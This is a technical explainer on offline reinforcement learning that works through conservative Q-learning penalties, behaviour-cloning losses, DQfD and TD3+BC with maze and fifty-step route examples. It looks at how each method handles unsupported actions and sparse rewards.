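# Conservative offline reinforcement learning and behaviour-cloning terms: how they penalise unsupported actions, and how they fare under sparse rewards

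## Learning from fixed data when rewards are rare

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program from a fixed record of what some earlier controller did and what rewards followed. The program cannot try an action and see what happens. Levine, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that this suits fields where experiments are expensive or dangerous. Hospitals, for instance, hold long treatment histories but cannot safely let a half-trained program practise on patients.

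To do better than the behaviour in a fixed dataset, a learner must judge actions that the data never shows, and it tends to overestimate their value. Two remedies are common. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a penalty that lowers the estimated value of such actions. A behaviour-cloning term instead pulls the learner towards the actions in the data. It is much less obvious that either remedy helps in the many tasks that give a reward only once, at the end of a long sequence of correct moves.

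### States, actions and values in a small maze

A maze of seven squares is enough to show the machinery:

```
            [D]
             |
[1]---[2]---[3]---[4]---[exit]
             |
            [B]
```

A robot starts in square 1 and has to reach the exit. D is a dead end, where the run stops, and B is a side entrance. The robot's current square is its state. In every state it has three actions, north, east and south, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. After each action it receives a reward, which is 1 for the move into the exit and 0 for every other move. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

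Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the direct route from square 1 takes four moves and is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. The Q-value of an action in a state is the estimated total discounted reward from taking that action and then following a policy. Q-learning estimates these values for the best policy with one repeated update, the Bellman backup:

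Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. If an action's outcome is random, the right-hand side becomes an average over next states. The target on the right contains an estimated Q-value, and training on such a target is called bootstrapping. Once the values converge, the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

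A maze program can keep its Q-values in a table and compare three numbers. A robot arm chooses among infinitely many combinations of joint movements, so no program can check them all. Actor-critic methods therefore train two neural networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor outputs an action. Training shifts the actor's output towards actions with high estimated Q-values. The actor replaces the maximum in the formula and, like the maximum, tends to favour actions whose Q-values are overestimated.

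### How ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed dataset

Suppose the dataset holds 100 runs. Eighty start in square 1, go east twice, then turn north into the dead end. The other 20 start at the side entrance B, go north to square 3, then east to the exit. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the data. It never went south from square 3, so south is an unsupported action there, which many papers call an "out-of-distribution action".

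The Q-value for south still has to start somewhere. Let the starting guess be 1.5, and let every other value start at 0. After training, the three actions in square 3 look like this:

| Action in square 3 | Times in the data | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| East | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| South | 0 | 0.729 | 1.5 |

The two actions in the data have correct values. But the backup for "east from square 2" uses the maximum over all three actions, which is 1.5, so it gives 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 instead of 0.81. One backup later, the value of "east from square 1" is 1.215 instead of 0.729. The final policy walks to square 3, then goes south to B and back north forever, so it never collects the reward, although twenty runs in the data did.

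A guess that was too low would have done no harm. If south had started at 0.2, east would have had the highest value and the robot would have gone east. Because taking the maximum favours high guesses, errors lead to overestimation even when they are not biased in either direction. With several untried actions in every state, at least one guess is likely to be too high and to be selected as the maximum.

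A robot learning online would correct the same mistake. It goes south, lands in B, and updates the value of south to 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.215. A second trip lowers the value to 0.98 and a third to 0.80, which is below 0.9, so the robot turns east. A robot learning offline can't make these trips, so the mistake remains. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) gives the exact result for Q-learning with a table of values. On a fixed dataset, it converges to the correct values for a different environment, in which every untried action ends the run immediately and gives its initial value estimate as the reward. Neural networks replace that initial estimate with an extrapolation from similar inputs, which can be just as wrong and can drift upwards as the network trains on the inflated targets.

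Fujimoto and colleagues also showed how severe the problem can be by training DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on recorded data from a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two copies of DDPG learned at the same time from identical data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did markedly worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from an expert, but the learner soon switched from the expert's actions to ones its critic overrated. More data does not necessarily help. Ten times as many runs through the maze would not change the 1.5 if none of them went south. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern on a simulated running robot. Returns stayed negative while the estimated values grew very large, whatever the size of the dataset.

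Still, the failure depends on the data. Levine and colleagues point out that when the behaviour policy chose its actions uniformly at random, every action is supported, and standard methods can do very well without any correction. The failure is worst with narrow data, which competent humans and working controllers tend to produce.

### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to avoid the error is to estimate no values at all. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to predict the action the behaviour policy took in each state in the dataset. It takes no maximum over actions and does no bootstrapping, so it never uses the value of an untried action.

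Behaviour cloning also makes no use of reward. In square 3 the clone goes north 80% of the time and east 20%, because those are the proportions in the data, and it reaches the exit in one run out of five. The Q-learner above never reaches it. But the cloning loss does not distinguish the twenty successful runs from the eighty failures, so any improvement on the data would be due to chance. A clone that always took the most common action would never reach the exit either.

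Even a policy cloned from perfect data has trouble with long tasks. If it errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, one mistake can take it into unfamiliar states where it keeps erring. According to Levine and colleagues, the best possible upper bound on the expected number of mistakes in a task of H steps grows as H²ε. At an error rate of 1%, that term is 1 mistake in 10 steps and 100 in 100 steps, where the bound is uninformative because the policy can't make more than one mistake per step. The term would shrink to Hε, or 1 mistake in 100 steps, if the policy could act and then receive correct labels for the states it reached, but offline training doesn't allow this.

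Behaviour cloning is therefore the baseline that any offline method has to beat, since a method that scores below it does worse with the rewards than cloning does without them.

### Sparse rewards and long routes

A sparse reward is constant almost everywhere and changes only on success. The maze gives a reward of 0 until the exit, where it gives 1. Another common convention gives −1 for every move until the goal. Both rank short routes above long ones, but they affect untried actions differently. If every move except the last gives −1, going east from square 3 is worth −1, so an untried action whose value starts at 0 already ranks above it.

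Often the goal varies. A goal-conditioned policy or value takes the desired goal as an extra input, so one network can handle several goals, such as reaching square 4 or reaching the exit. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) study this setting in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. The learner must use data without reward labels to learn to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible, with a reward that registers only success. Failed runs become useful in this setting. The eighty that ended in D, for example, are good demonstrations of how to reach square 3.

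When rewards are sparse, most of the data carries no direct evidence about which actions are good. If the maze gave a small reward for every step closer to the exit, the data would show directly that the first move east is good. Because the only reward is at the exit, none of the eighty runs from square 1 contains any reward, and the average outcome of going east from there is 0. The learner can find out that the move is good only if value propagates back from the exit, one transition per backup. The first pass over the data gives "east from 4" its value of 1. The second gives "east from 3" its value of 0.9, the third reaches square 2, and the fourth reaches square 1.

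This also joins parts of separate runs. No recorded run goes from square 1 to the exit, but one group covers the way to square 3 and the other covers the way from there to the exit. Combining parts of different trajectories into a new route is called stitching, and it is the main reason to prefer reinforcement learning to cloning on mixed data. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact stitching, where the two parts share a waypoint like square 3, from generalised stitching, where they do not. Generalised stitching matters more in practice because two movements of a real robot almost never pass through exactly the same state. In the paper's box-moving puzzles, networks that learned from complete recorded returns, without bootstrapping, could also stitch. Bootstrapping gave a modest advantage, but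 using a larger network helped more. The agents collected their own data, so the result may not carry over to a fixed dataset.

The horizon is the number of steps between a decision and the reward it affects. Discounting limits it to roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, about 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, because later rewards hardly count. Each step in carrying the reward's value back to the decision can also add error. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that along a fixed route without discounting, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors between that state and the end. Over 100 steps, independent errors with a typical size of 0.01 add up to about 0.1, but if they all have the same sign, they add up to 1, as much as the whole reward. Discounting limits this build-up to around 1/(1−γ) steps.

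The effect of such errors on the policy depends on their size relative to the action gap, the difference in value between the best action in a state and the others. This gap is tiny far from the goal. At γ = 0.99, a robot 100 moves from the exit has a value of 0.370, and bumping into a wall first lowers that to 0.366, so an error of 0.01 is enough to hide the difference.

Value can propagate back only along transitions in the dataset. Coverage describes how well the data includes the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, defines it using the ratio of how often a policy visits a state and action to how often the data does. In the maze, "east from 3" makes up a quarter of the moves on the direct route but only 20 of the 300 recorded moves, which gives a harmless ratio of 3.75. For a policy that goes south from square 3, the ratio is infinite. Single-policy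 coverage requires the ratio to be bounded for one good policy, and the maze data meets this requirement. All-policy coverage requires the same bound for every policy, which rarely holds in large problems.

### Four separate causes of failure

An offline method can score badly on a sparse-reward task for at least four reasons, and the score alone is not enough to identify which.

- The correction can be too strong. In square 3 the right action is four times rarer in the data than the wrong one, so a cloning term pulls north. Far from the goal, a conservative penalty need only shift values by more than the 0.004 action gap to reverse a correct choice. Varying the strength of the correction while everything else stays the same tests for this.
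- Errors can build up over the horizon with no unsupported action involved. Park and colleagues isolated this cause with a "combination lock", a chain of up to 4,096 states in which one wrong action sends the learner back to the start. Their data covered every state and action evenly, so the learner needed no conservatism. Ordinary one-step Q-learning still fell behind a version that backed values up 64 steps at a time, and its value errors were much larger.
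- The data may not contain the route. Without the twenty runs from B, no recorded move leads from square 3 towards the exit, and a better treatment of unsupported actions cannot supply the missing evidence.
- Exploration may be missing. This matters most in online fine-tuning, when the program goes on training by acting in the environment after its offline phase. The inflated value of south was a disaster offline, but online it was what made the robot try the action and learn the truth. A method that removes such optimism may also remove the trials, and where reward is sparse, a policy that stays close to unsuccessful data may never meet a success to learn from.

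## How conservative Q-learning lowers the value of unsupported actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers guesses like the maze robot's 1.5 for going south by adding a conservative penalty to the training loss. To implement this, Kumar and colleagues added only about 20 lines of code to standard methods. Unlike most earlier approaches, theirs needed no separate model of the behaviour policy.

### Pushing values down, and partly back up

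Ordinary training minimises the squared difference between each Q-value and its backup target, which we can write as y(s, a). Kumar and colleagues start by adding the average Q-value under a chosen distribution of actions, μ:

α · E[Q(s, a), with a from μ] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y(s, a))², with a from the data]

E stands for an average, and the weight α sets the strength of the penalty. Both averages use states from the dataset and differ only in their actions, because a backup may use the value of an untried action, but only at a recorded state.

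In a table every Q-value is a separate number, so setting the derivative to zero gives the exact minimum. For one action in one state, the penalty contributes α · μ(a|s) to the derivative. The squared error contributes π_β(a|s) · (Q − y), where π_β(a|s) is the share of visits to the state in which the data takes that action. The two cancel when

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − α · μ(a|s) / π_β(a|s)

Every value that μ touches falls. Rare actions fall furthest, because few recorded examples hold their values in place.

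This also lowers the values of well-supported actions, for which the data gives good estimates. Kumar and colleagues therefore subtract the average Q-value of the data's own actions from the penalty, which becomes α · (E[Q under μ] − E[Q under π_β]). The same calculation now gives

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − α · (μ(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1)

An action loses value only if μ picks it more often than the data does. If μ picks it less often, it gains value.

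Neither formula works for an action that the data never takes, because π_β is then zero. No squared error opposes the push, and in a table the value would fall without limit. The proofs avoid this by assuming that the data takes every action at least occasionally. To see the size of the shifts, suppose that 1% of the visits to square 3 go south, 20% go east and 79% go north. Let μ be uniform and α be 0.01. One update then moves the three values as follows:

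| Action in square 3 | Share of the data | Shift from the push down alone | Shift with the push up added |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 79% | −0.004 | +0.006 |
| East | 20% | −0.017 | −0.007 |
| South | 1% | −0.333 | −0.323 |

South loses almost fifty times as much value as east, as intended. But east, the correct move, also loses a little, and north, which leads to the dead end, gains. The penalty depends on how often an action appears in the data, not on how well it turns out. This does no harm here because east is worth 0.9 more than north and the penalty narrows the difference by only 0.013.

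### The log-sum-exp form

A uniform μ spends much of its push on actions that no policy would choose. Overestimates do harm when the policy selects them, so μ should resemble the policy that the current Q-values favour. Kumar and colleagues let μ maximise the penalty, with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly μ spreads its probability. The best μ is then proportional to exp(Q), and substituting it gives the version they call CQL(H), whose penalty is

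α · E[log Σ exp Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a), with a from the data]]

The sum runs over all actions, and the outer average runs over the states in the dataset. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. With the maze's original values of 0 for north, 0.9 for east and 1.5 for south, it is 2.07. Minimising it pushes down each action's value in proportion to that action's share of the sum, which is 13% for north, 31% for east and 56% for south. These actions appear 80%, 20% and 0% of the time in the original data, so the net effect is a strong push down on south, a slight push down on east and a strong push up on north. As the value of south falls, its share shrinks and the push on it weakens.

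*Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this form with the plain average and prefers it in practice because it concentrates on actions with high values. How sharply it concentrates depends on a temperature that divides the Q-values before the exponential, which is 1 in CQL(H). In a task with a single reward of 1, correct Q-values lie between 0 and 1, so the push on one action can be at most e (about 2.72) times the push on another. A hundred moves from the exit, where the action gap is only 0.004, the pushes are practically equal. CQL(H) then acts much like CQL with a uniform μ, and it pushes an overestimated value down much harder than the others only if the error is large compared with 1.

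A robot arm can take infinitely many actions, so the sum must be estimated. Kumar and colleagues drew ten actions at random and ten from the current policy in each state, and corrected for how likely each draw was. This estimate becomes noisy when an action has many dimensions. A variant called CQL(ρ) reweights actions from the previous policy instead. It trained more steadily on a simulated hand with 24 joints, but on a simulated running robot its return was 3,996, compared with 7,235 for CQL(H). Kumar and colleagues derived a third variant, CQL(var), which penalises the variance of the Q-values across actions.

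### What the proofs guarantee

The push-down term on its own keeps the learned Q-value of every action in every recorded state at or below its true value. Each backup subtracts a penalty, and these penalties add up along the future path just as rewards do. Without sampling error, any positive α is enough to guarantee this bound. With finite data, random outcomes can make a backup too high, by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. The bound then holds with high probability if α is large enough to cover that error. The proof assumes a table of values, bounded rewards, and a μ that uses only actions found in the data.

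Adding the push-up term loses this guarantee for single actions, because common actions gain value. What survives is a bound on the policy's expected value. If μ equals the policy π, the average shift in a state is

−α · Σ π(a|s) · (π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1)

This is never positive, and it is zero only if the policy copies the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes CQL as pessimistic about the value of a policy. The term that pushes values up has to use the data's own action distribution. Kumar and colleagues show that with any other distribution, some policy breaks the bound unless the squared error is reweighted to match.

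"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" checks the bound on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot by comparing each method's predicted values with the returns its policy earned. CQL(H) underestimated the returns by 7 to 43, and the push-down term alone underestimated them by 23 to 157. BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the policy near the data's actions but does not penalise Q-values, overestimated them by 4 to 1,399. Taking the lowest of 20 separately trained Q-networks still overestimated them by more than 2,000. The extra pessimism from omitting the push-up term also lowered the return on medium-quality data from 1,866 to 1,028, but the return hardly changed on a mixture of medium and expert data.

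CQL(H) derives μ from the Q-values, so μ may differ from the policy in use. The bound therefore needs one more condition, that the policy stays close enough to the one proportional to exp(Q). For this reason, Kumar and colleagues trained the actor no faster than the critic, and usually more slowly.

Another theorem is that a large enough α makes the learned value gap between the data's actions and the rest bigger than the true one, even when earlier errors favoured the unsupported actions. In the maze table, the shifts average zero over the data's own actions and −0.108 over a uniform μ, so the update widens the gap between the two average values by 0.108. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the policy consequently chooses the data's actions more often as α rises.

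The same effect appeared with neural networks. On expert data from the hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues compared the value of each recorded action with the highest value among several random actions. Under BEAR, the random action had the higher value, the difference grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. Under CQL, the recorded action generally kept the higher value. CQL widens the gap in value between common and rare actions. Where most recorded actions are wrong, this narrows or reverses the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the others.

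The last guarantee, safe policy improvement, is that with high probability the return of CQL's policy is at least that of the behaviour policy minus a margin. This margin is a sampling error minus the policy's improvement as estimated from the data. The sampling error carries a factor of γ/(1−γ)², which is 9,900 at γ = 0.99, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of visits to each state. In a task whose return is at most 1, the guarantee is therefore uninformative unless the dataset is very large or the environment has little randomness. A policy that copies the data also satisfies the guarantee, even if it never reaches the goal.

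All of these results are for tabular Q-functions. Kumar and colleagues extended the lower bound to linear functions and to neural networks trained one small gradient step at a time, using an approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights. They left a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work.

### Choosing the weight

One way to set α is by hand. In their Atari experiments, Kumar and colleagues set α to 4 when they trained on 1% of the recorded play and to 1 when they trained on 10%. This agrees with the theory, in which a smaller dataset needs a larger α to cover its sampling error.

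The other way to set α is to treat it as a Lagrange multiplier and adjust it during training. The user sets a limit on the difference between the log-sum-exp and the average value of the data's actions. α rises while the difference is above the limit and falls towards zero while it is below. In simulated mazes, automatic tuning did much better than a fixed α of 5. Its average return in one maze was 0.53, compared with 0.21 for the fixed α.

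The results are sensitive to the budget. Kumar and colleagues tried 2, 5 and 10. A budget of 2 sometimes sent α into the millions and Q-values down to around minus one million. On human demonstrations, a budget of 10 was too loose in a number of cases and let Q-values rise above one million, whereas 5 kept them below the true values. Kumar and colleagues could choose the budget without running the policy, by watching the predicted Q-values on the dataset.

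They don't explain the runaway α, but the formula suggests a reason. The difference is the cloning loss for a policy proportional to exp(Q), so with a finite set of actions it can never fall below the entropy of the data's choices. It reaches this minimum when the policy matches the data. For an 80–20 split between two actions, the entropy is 0.50, so a budget of 0.3 would be impossible to meet and α would grow throughout training. Continuous actions have a similar minimum.

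### The penalty as a distance from the data

The lower bounds describe Q-values. Kumar and colleagues also worked out which policy these values lead to. It is the policy that maximises

J(π) − α/(1−γ) · E[D(s)], where D(s) = Σ π(a|s) · (π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1)

J(π) is the policy's return in the empirical problem, a copy of the environment that contains only the recorded transitions. The average is over the states the policy visits in that copy, with later visits weighted less. The factor 1/(1−γ) turns this average into a discounted sum, so the policy in effect incurs a penalty of α · D(s) in every state it visits. The result is Theorem 3.5 of the 2020 paper. Kumar (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets*, restates it and explicitly limits it to the tabular case.

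D is a standard quantity. The chi-squared divergence between two distributions takes the squared difference for each action, divides it by the reference probability and adds up the results. Expanding the square, and using the fact that probabilities sum to 1, gives

Σ (π − π_β)² / π_β = Σ π²/π_β − 2 Σ π + Σ π_β = Σ π²/π_β − 1 = Σ π · (π/π_β − 1)

Kumar and colleagues had used nearly the same algebra to show that D is never negative. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) identified D as the chi-squared divergence.

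For a policy that always takes one particular action, D = 1/p − 1, where p is that action's probability in the data. The penalty αD is therefore α for an action taken half the time, 9α for one taken 10% of the time, and 99α for one taken 1% of the time. It is infinite for an action that never appears in the data, which is how CQL rules out the robot's endless trips south.

*Extreme Q-Learning* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. Its penalty grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so the penalties for the same three actions are about 0.7, 2.3 and 4.6 times its weight. *Extreme Q-Learning* argues that this makes its method more robust to random actions in the data. The argument is only partly convincing, because both divergences penalise a policy for choosing actions that are rare in the data. They differ only in how large the penalty is, although the difference is large for an action with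 a probability of 1%.

The penalty depends on proportions, not counts. An action with 10 examples out of 100 receives the same penalty as one with 10,000 out of 100,000, even though the second has a far more reliable value estimate. With α fixed, the penalty keeps pulling the learned policy towards the behaviour policy, however much data of the same kind is added. Kumar and colleagues outline a variant that divides the penalty by the number of examples, so that it vanishes as the data grows, but their experiments use the proportional form.

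This also complicates the usual case for penalising values. Kumar argues that policy-constraint methods keep the policy near the data even where the Q-values of unsupported actions are not too high. Tabular CQL does the same, because its penalty for a rare action is α · (1/p − 1) whether the action's estimated value is right or wrong. Any advantage over a policy constraint must come from the particular divergence or from the penalty's effect on neural networks, such as the one in the hopping-robot experiment.

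### A fifty-step route with one reward

Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, the robot must make 50 moves before the rewarded one, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The route is then worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. Each of the first ten states has two actions. The correct one makes up 10% of the actions recorded there, and the wrong one forfeits the reward. After those states, the data contains only correct actions. As in the maze, runs that start further along supply the later parts of the route.

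Following the route costs 9α in each of the first ten states and nothing afterwards. With discounting, the total is

9α · (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) = 9α · 9.56 ≈ 86α

A policy that clones the data incurs no penalty, but it makes all ten right choices only once in ten billion runs, so its return is practically zero. The route therefore beats cloning only if 86α is less than 0.605, so α must be below about 0.007.

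A policy may also choose actions at random, and the best policy changes abruptly around this point. If the policy takes the right action with probability q, the penalty in that state is α · (q − 0.1)²/0.09. Working backwards from the goal then gives the best q for every state. At α = 0.006, the best policy takes the right action every time. At 0.007 it completes the route in about 49% of runs, and at 0.01 in about 0.2%. As α rises, the probability of the right action falls first in the earliest states, where the penalties still to come cancel most of the goal's value.

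The limit on α varies with the number of uncommon choices and with how often the data makes them:

| States that need the choice | Share of the data that makes it | Total penalty | Route beats cloning if α is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 44α | 0.014 |
| 10 | 10% | 86α | 0.0070 |
| 50 | 10% | 355α | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 1% | 947α | 0.00064 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1α | 0.37 |

The first three routes all earn 0.605. Each additional rare action adds to the penalty, but reaching the goal is still rewarded only once. Suppose instead that each right move earned a reward of 1 immediately, and that a wrong move earned nothing but did not end the run. Rewards would then come as often as penalties. In each state, the right action would earn 0.9 more than cloning and incur a penalty of 9α, so it would be worth taking for any α below 0.1, however long the route.

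A long route causes trouble for CQL only when it needs many actions that are rare in the data. In the last row, the right actions are common in the data, and CQL tolerates an α fifty times higher than in the second row. The original maze is also easy because its direct route contains only one uncommon action, east from square 3. That route beats cloning for any α below 0.18. CQL solves this maze, while ordinary Q-learning goes in circles.

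On such routes, the lower bound can require a larger α than the distant reward allows. For the bound on a policy's value to hold, α · D must be at least as large as the sampling error in each state. For one of the first ten states, with 10,000 recorded visits and the constant in the error bound set to 1 for illustration, the proof requires an α of at least 0.11, about sixteen times what the route allows. In a deterministic environment, the sampling error is zero, so any positive α is enough and the conflict disappears. Because the proof covers the worst case, a smaller α may well be safe in practice.

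The example follows the policy described in Theorem 3.5 and keeps a separate value for every state. In a neural network, updating the value of one state also changes the values of similar states, and CQL(H) distributes its penalty differently. The value 0.007 therefore doesn't indicate the right setting for a real robot.

The effect of α also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is multiplied by 100, all correct Q-values grow by a factor of 100. The squared error grows by a factor of 10,000 but the penalty by only 100, so the penalty has a hundredth of its former weight relative to the error. In general, multiplying the rewards by c is equivalent to dividing α by c. If the reward for reaching the goal in the example were 100 instead of 1, the limit on α would rise from 0.007 to 0.7, with no other change in the task or the data. Comparing an α of 5 in one paper with an α of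 0.5 in another therefore requires knowing how each paper scaled its rewards.

This equivalence is exact when the penalty is a plain average of Q-values. It fails for the log-sum-exp, because larger Q-values also concentrate the penalty on the highest-valued action. Restoring it requires scaling the temperature by the same factor as the rewards. Automatic tuning doesn't avoid the problem, because the budget is measured in the same units as the Q-values.

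## How a behaviour-cloning term holds the policy near the data

When a program chooses from a short list of actions, the standard behaviour-cloning loss and conservative Q-learning's CQL(H) penalty are the same formula. They differ when actions are continuous, because cloning then acts on a separate actor network.

### Q-learning from demonstrations

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, combined cloning with DQN, a neural network that takes in the screen of an Atari game and outputs a Q-value for each of 18 joystick actions. Their method, DQfD, starts offline, with 750,000 updates on recorded human play. It then plays the game and trains on a mixture of its own play and the demonstrations, which it never deletes. The offline phase adds up four losses:

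- The one-step loss is the squared difference between a Q-value and its backup target. One copy of the network picks the best next action and another supplies its value, which reduces overestimation.
- The n-step loss uses a target with ten recorded rewards before the first estimated Q-value, so one update carries a distant reward back ten steps.
- The large-margin loss raises the demonstrator's action above all the others.
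- Weight decay penalises large network weights, to limit overfitting to a small dataset.

The first three have a weight of 1 and weight decay has a weight of 0.00001. For a demonstrated action a_E, the large-margin loss is

max [Q(s, a) + ℓ(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

where the maximum is over all actions, and ℓ(a) is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for any other. Hester and colleagues added it because demonstrations leave most actions untried. Without it, the backup would pick the highest of the untested values and spread it through the network, as happened with the robot's 1.5 for going south.

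Suppose a demonstrator goes east from square 3 of the maze, where the values are 0 for north, 0.9 for east and 1.5 for south. With a margin of 0.8 added to the actions the demonstrator didn't take, the maximum is 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3, so the loss is 2.3 − 0.9 = 1.4. Training lowers south's value and raises east's until east's is 0.8 higher, when the loss reaches zero. If the backups hold east at 0.9, south ends at 0.1 or below. South's true value is 0.729, but this underestimate does no harm because east is the better move.

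The margin favours the demonstrator's action whether or not it is right. In the original maze data, 80% of the visits to square 3 go north, so the same loss favours north, which leads to the dead end. With DQfD's weights and no weight decay, the losses balance at values of 0.19 for north and 0.15 for east, so the robot goes north. The backups alone would have given 0 for north and 0.9 for east.

Hester and colleagues tested deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD) on 42 games. For each game, they recorded one human player over three to twelve sessions, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions. Over the first million steps of online play, DQfD scored higher than the same kind of network without demonstrations in 41 games. The network without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat its best demonstration in 14 games, whereas pure cloning scored below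 the demonstrator in every game.

Some of DQfD's largest gains came in games with sparse rewards. It scored 4,740 on Montezuma's Revenge, against a previous best of 3,706, and 40,908 on Private Eye, against 15,807. On Pitfall, which has many penalties and very few rewards, it averaged 51 points when no earlier method had scored above zero. It also beat a method designed for exploration on four of the six sparse-reward games both had played. DQfD reached these scores after up to 200 million steps of online play, so they reflect the value of demonstrations as a starting point, not what the losses achieve on a fixed dataset. DQfD also compressed rewards with a logarithm, whereas DQN had cut every reward down to 1. Part of the gain on Private Eye, where some rewards are 25,000 and others 10, may come from that change.

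Hester and colleagues got better evidence on the losses by removing them one at a time on Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert. Without the large-margin loss, the agent began online play with a much lower score and improved more slowly. Removing the n-step loss lowered the initial score nearly as much. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) later used DQfD with a learned model of human preferences in place of the game's rewards, and kept the large-margin loss on expert demonstrations.

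### The cloning loss that equals CQL's penalty

Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with an earlier method, Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories, which used cross-entropy in place of the margin. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training classifiers. To apply it to DQN, a softmax first turns the Q-values into probabilities:

softmax(Q)(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded action. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so

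−log softmax(Q)(a) = log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

The right-hand side, averaged over the dataset, is exactly the CQL(H) penalty. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) pointed out this equivalence in *Action-Quantized Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Skill Learning*. Beeson, Ireland and Montana (2024) repeated the derivation in *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* and showed that the equivalence also holds separately for each part of a composite action, such as the settings of several motors.

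Adding α times this cloning loss to DQN's squared error therefore gives CQL(H), with the same results and the same dependence on the scale of the rewards. Each action's share of the sum, which sets how strongly CQL(H) pushes that action's value down, is its softmax probability.

Reading the penalty as a cloning loss also shows why it conflicts with correct Q-values in a sparse-reward task. Suppose an expert always picks the same one of 18 actions, and the task has a single reward of 1. Correct Q-values lie between 0 and 1, so the softmax can give the expert's action a probability of at most e/(e + 17), or 14%. A good clone would give it 99%, which requires its Q-value to exceed the others by 7.4. The penalty keeps pushing the Q-values towards that gap, and only the squared-error term counteracts it.

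DQfD's large-margin loss is closely related to the log-sum-exp penalty, but it falls to zero once the recorded action leads by the margin. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* includes a temperature T in the penalty, which is then T · log Σ exp(Q/T) − Q(a), apart from a constant. As T falls to zero, the first term approaches max Q. For the original values in square 3, it falls from 2.07 at T = 1 to 1.500 at T = 0.1. The penalty therefore approaches max Q − Q(a), which is DQfD's loss without the margin. This is zero whenever the recorded action ties for the highest value, even if all the Q-values are equal, so DQfD needs the margin of 0.8 to put the recorded action clearly ahead.

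On Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, the margin loss did better than cross-entropy, but two games are too few to settle which form is best. Both did much better than two methods that trained on demonstrations with no cloning loss.

With continuous actions, the penalty is estimated from sampled actions. A code sketch in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten random actions and one from the current policy. The recorded action may not be among these eleven, so the estimate can fall below zero, which is impossible for the cross-entropy of a discrete choice. Luo and colleagues tested continuous CQL in a simulated maze, with only three optimal demonstrations as data. As training went on, the sampled penalty drifted away from its exact value and the return fell sharply. A version that first reduced the actions in each state to a short learned list could compute the penalty exactly,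 and it trained steadily. They note that more tuning might have fixed the continuous version.

### Cloning in the actor: TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the critic alone and changed one line of the actor's training. They started from TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. In TD3+BC, the actor's output π(s) maximises the average over the dataset of

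λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. The squared difference is the cloning term. Its size doesn't depend on the rewards: if actions run from −1 to 1, it is never more than 4. Q-values can have any size, so Fujimoto and Gu divide by their average magnitude:

λ = α / mean |Q(s, a)|

TD3+BC uses α = 2.5 throughout and estimates the mean absolute Q-value from each minibatch. A larger α means more cloning in CQL but less in TD3+BC. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves TD3+BC's balance unchanged, so it avoids CQL's sensitivity to reward scale. Dividing by the mean causes a different problem if no recorded run reaches the goal, because all the true Q-values are then zero and the division scales up the critic's errors to an average size of 2.5.

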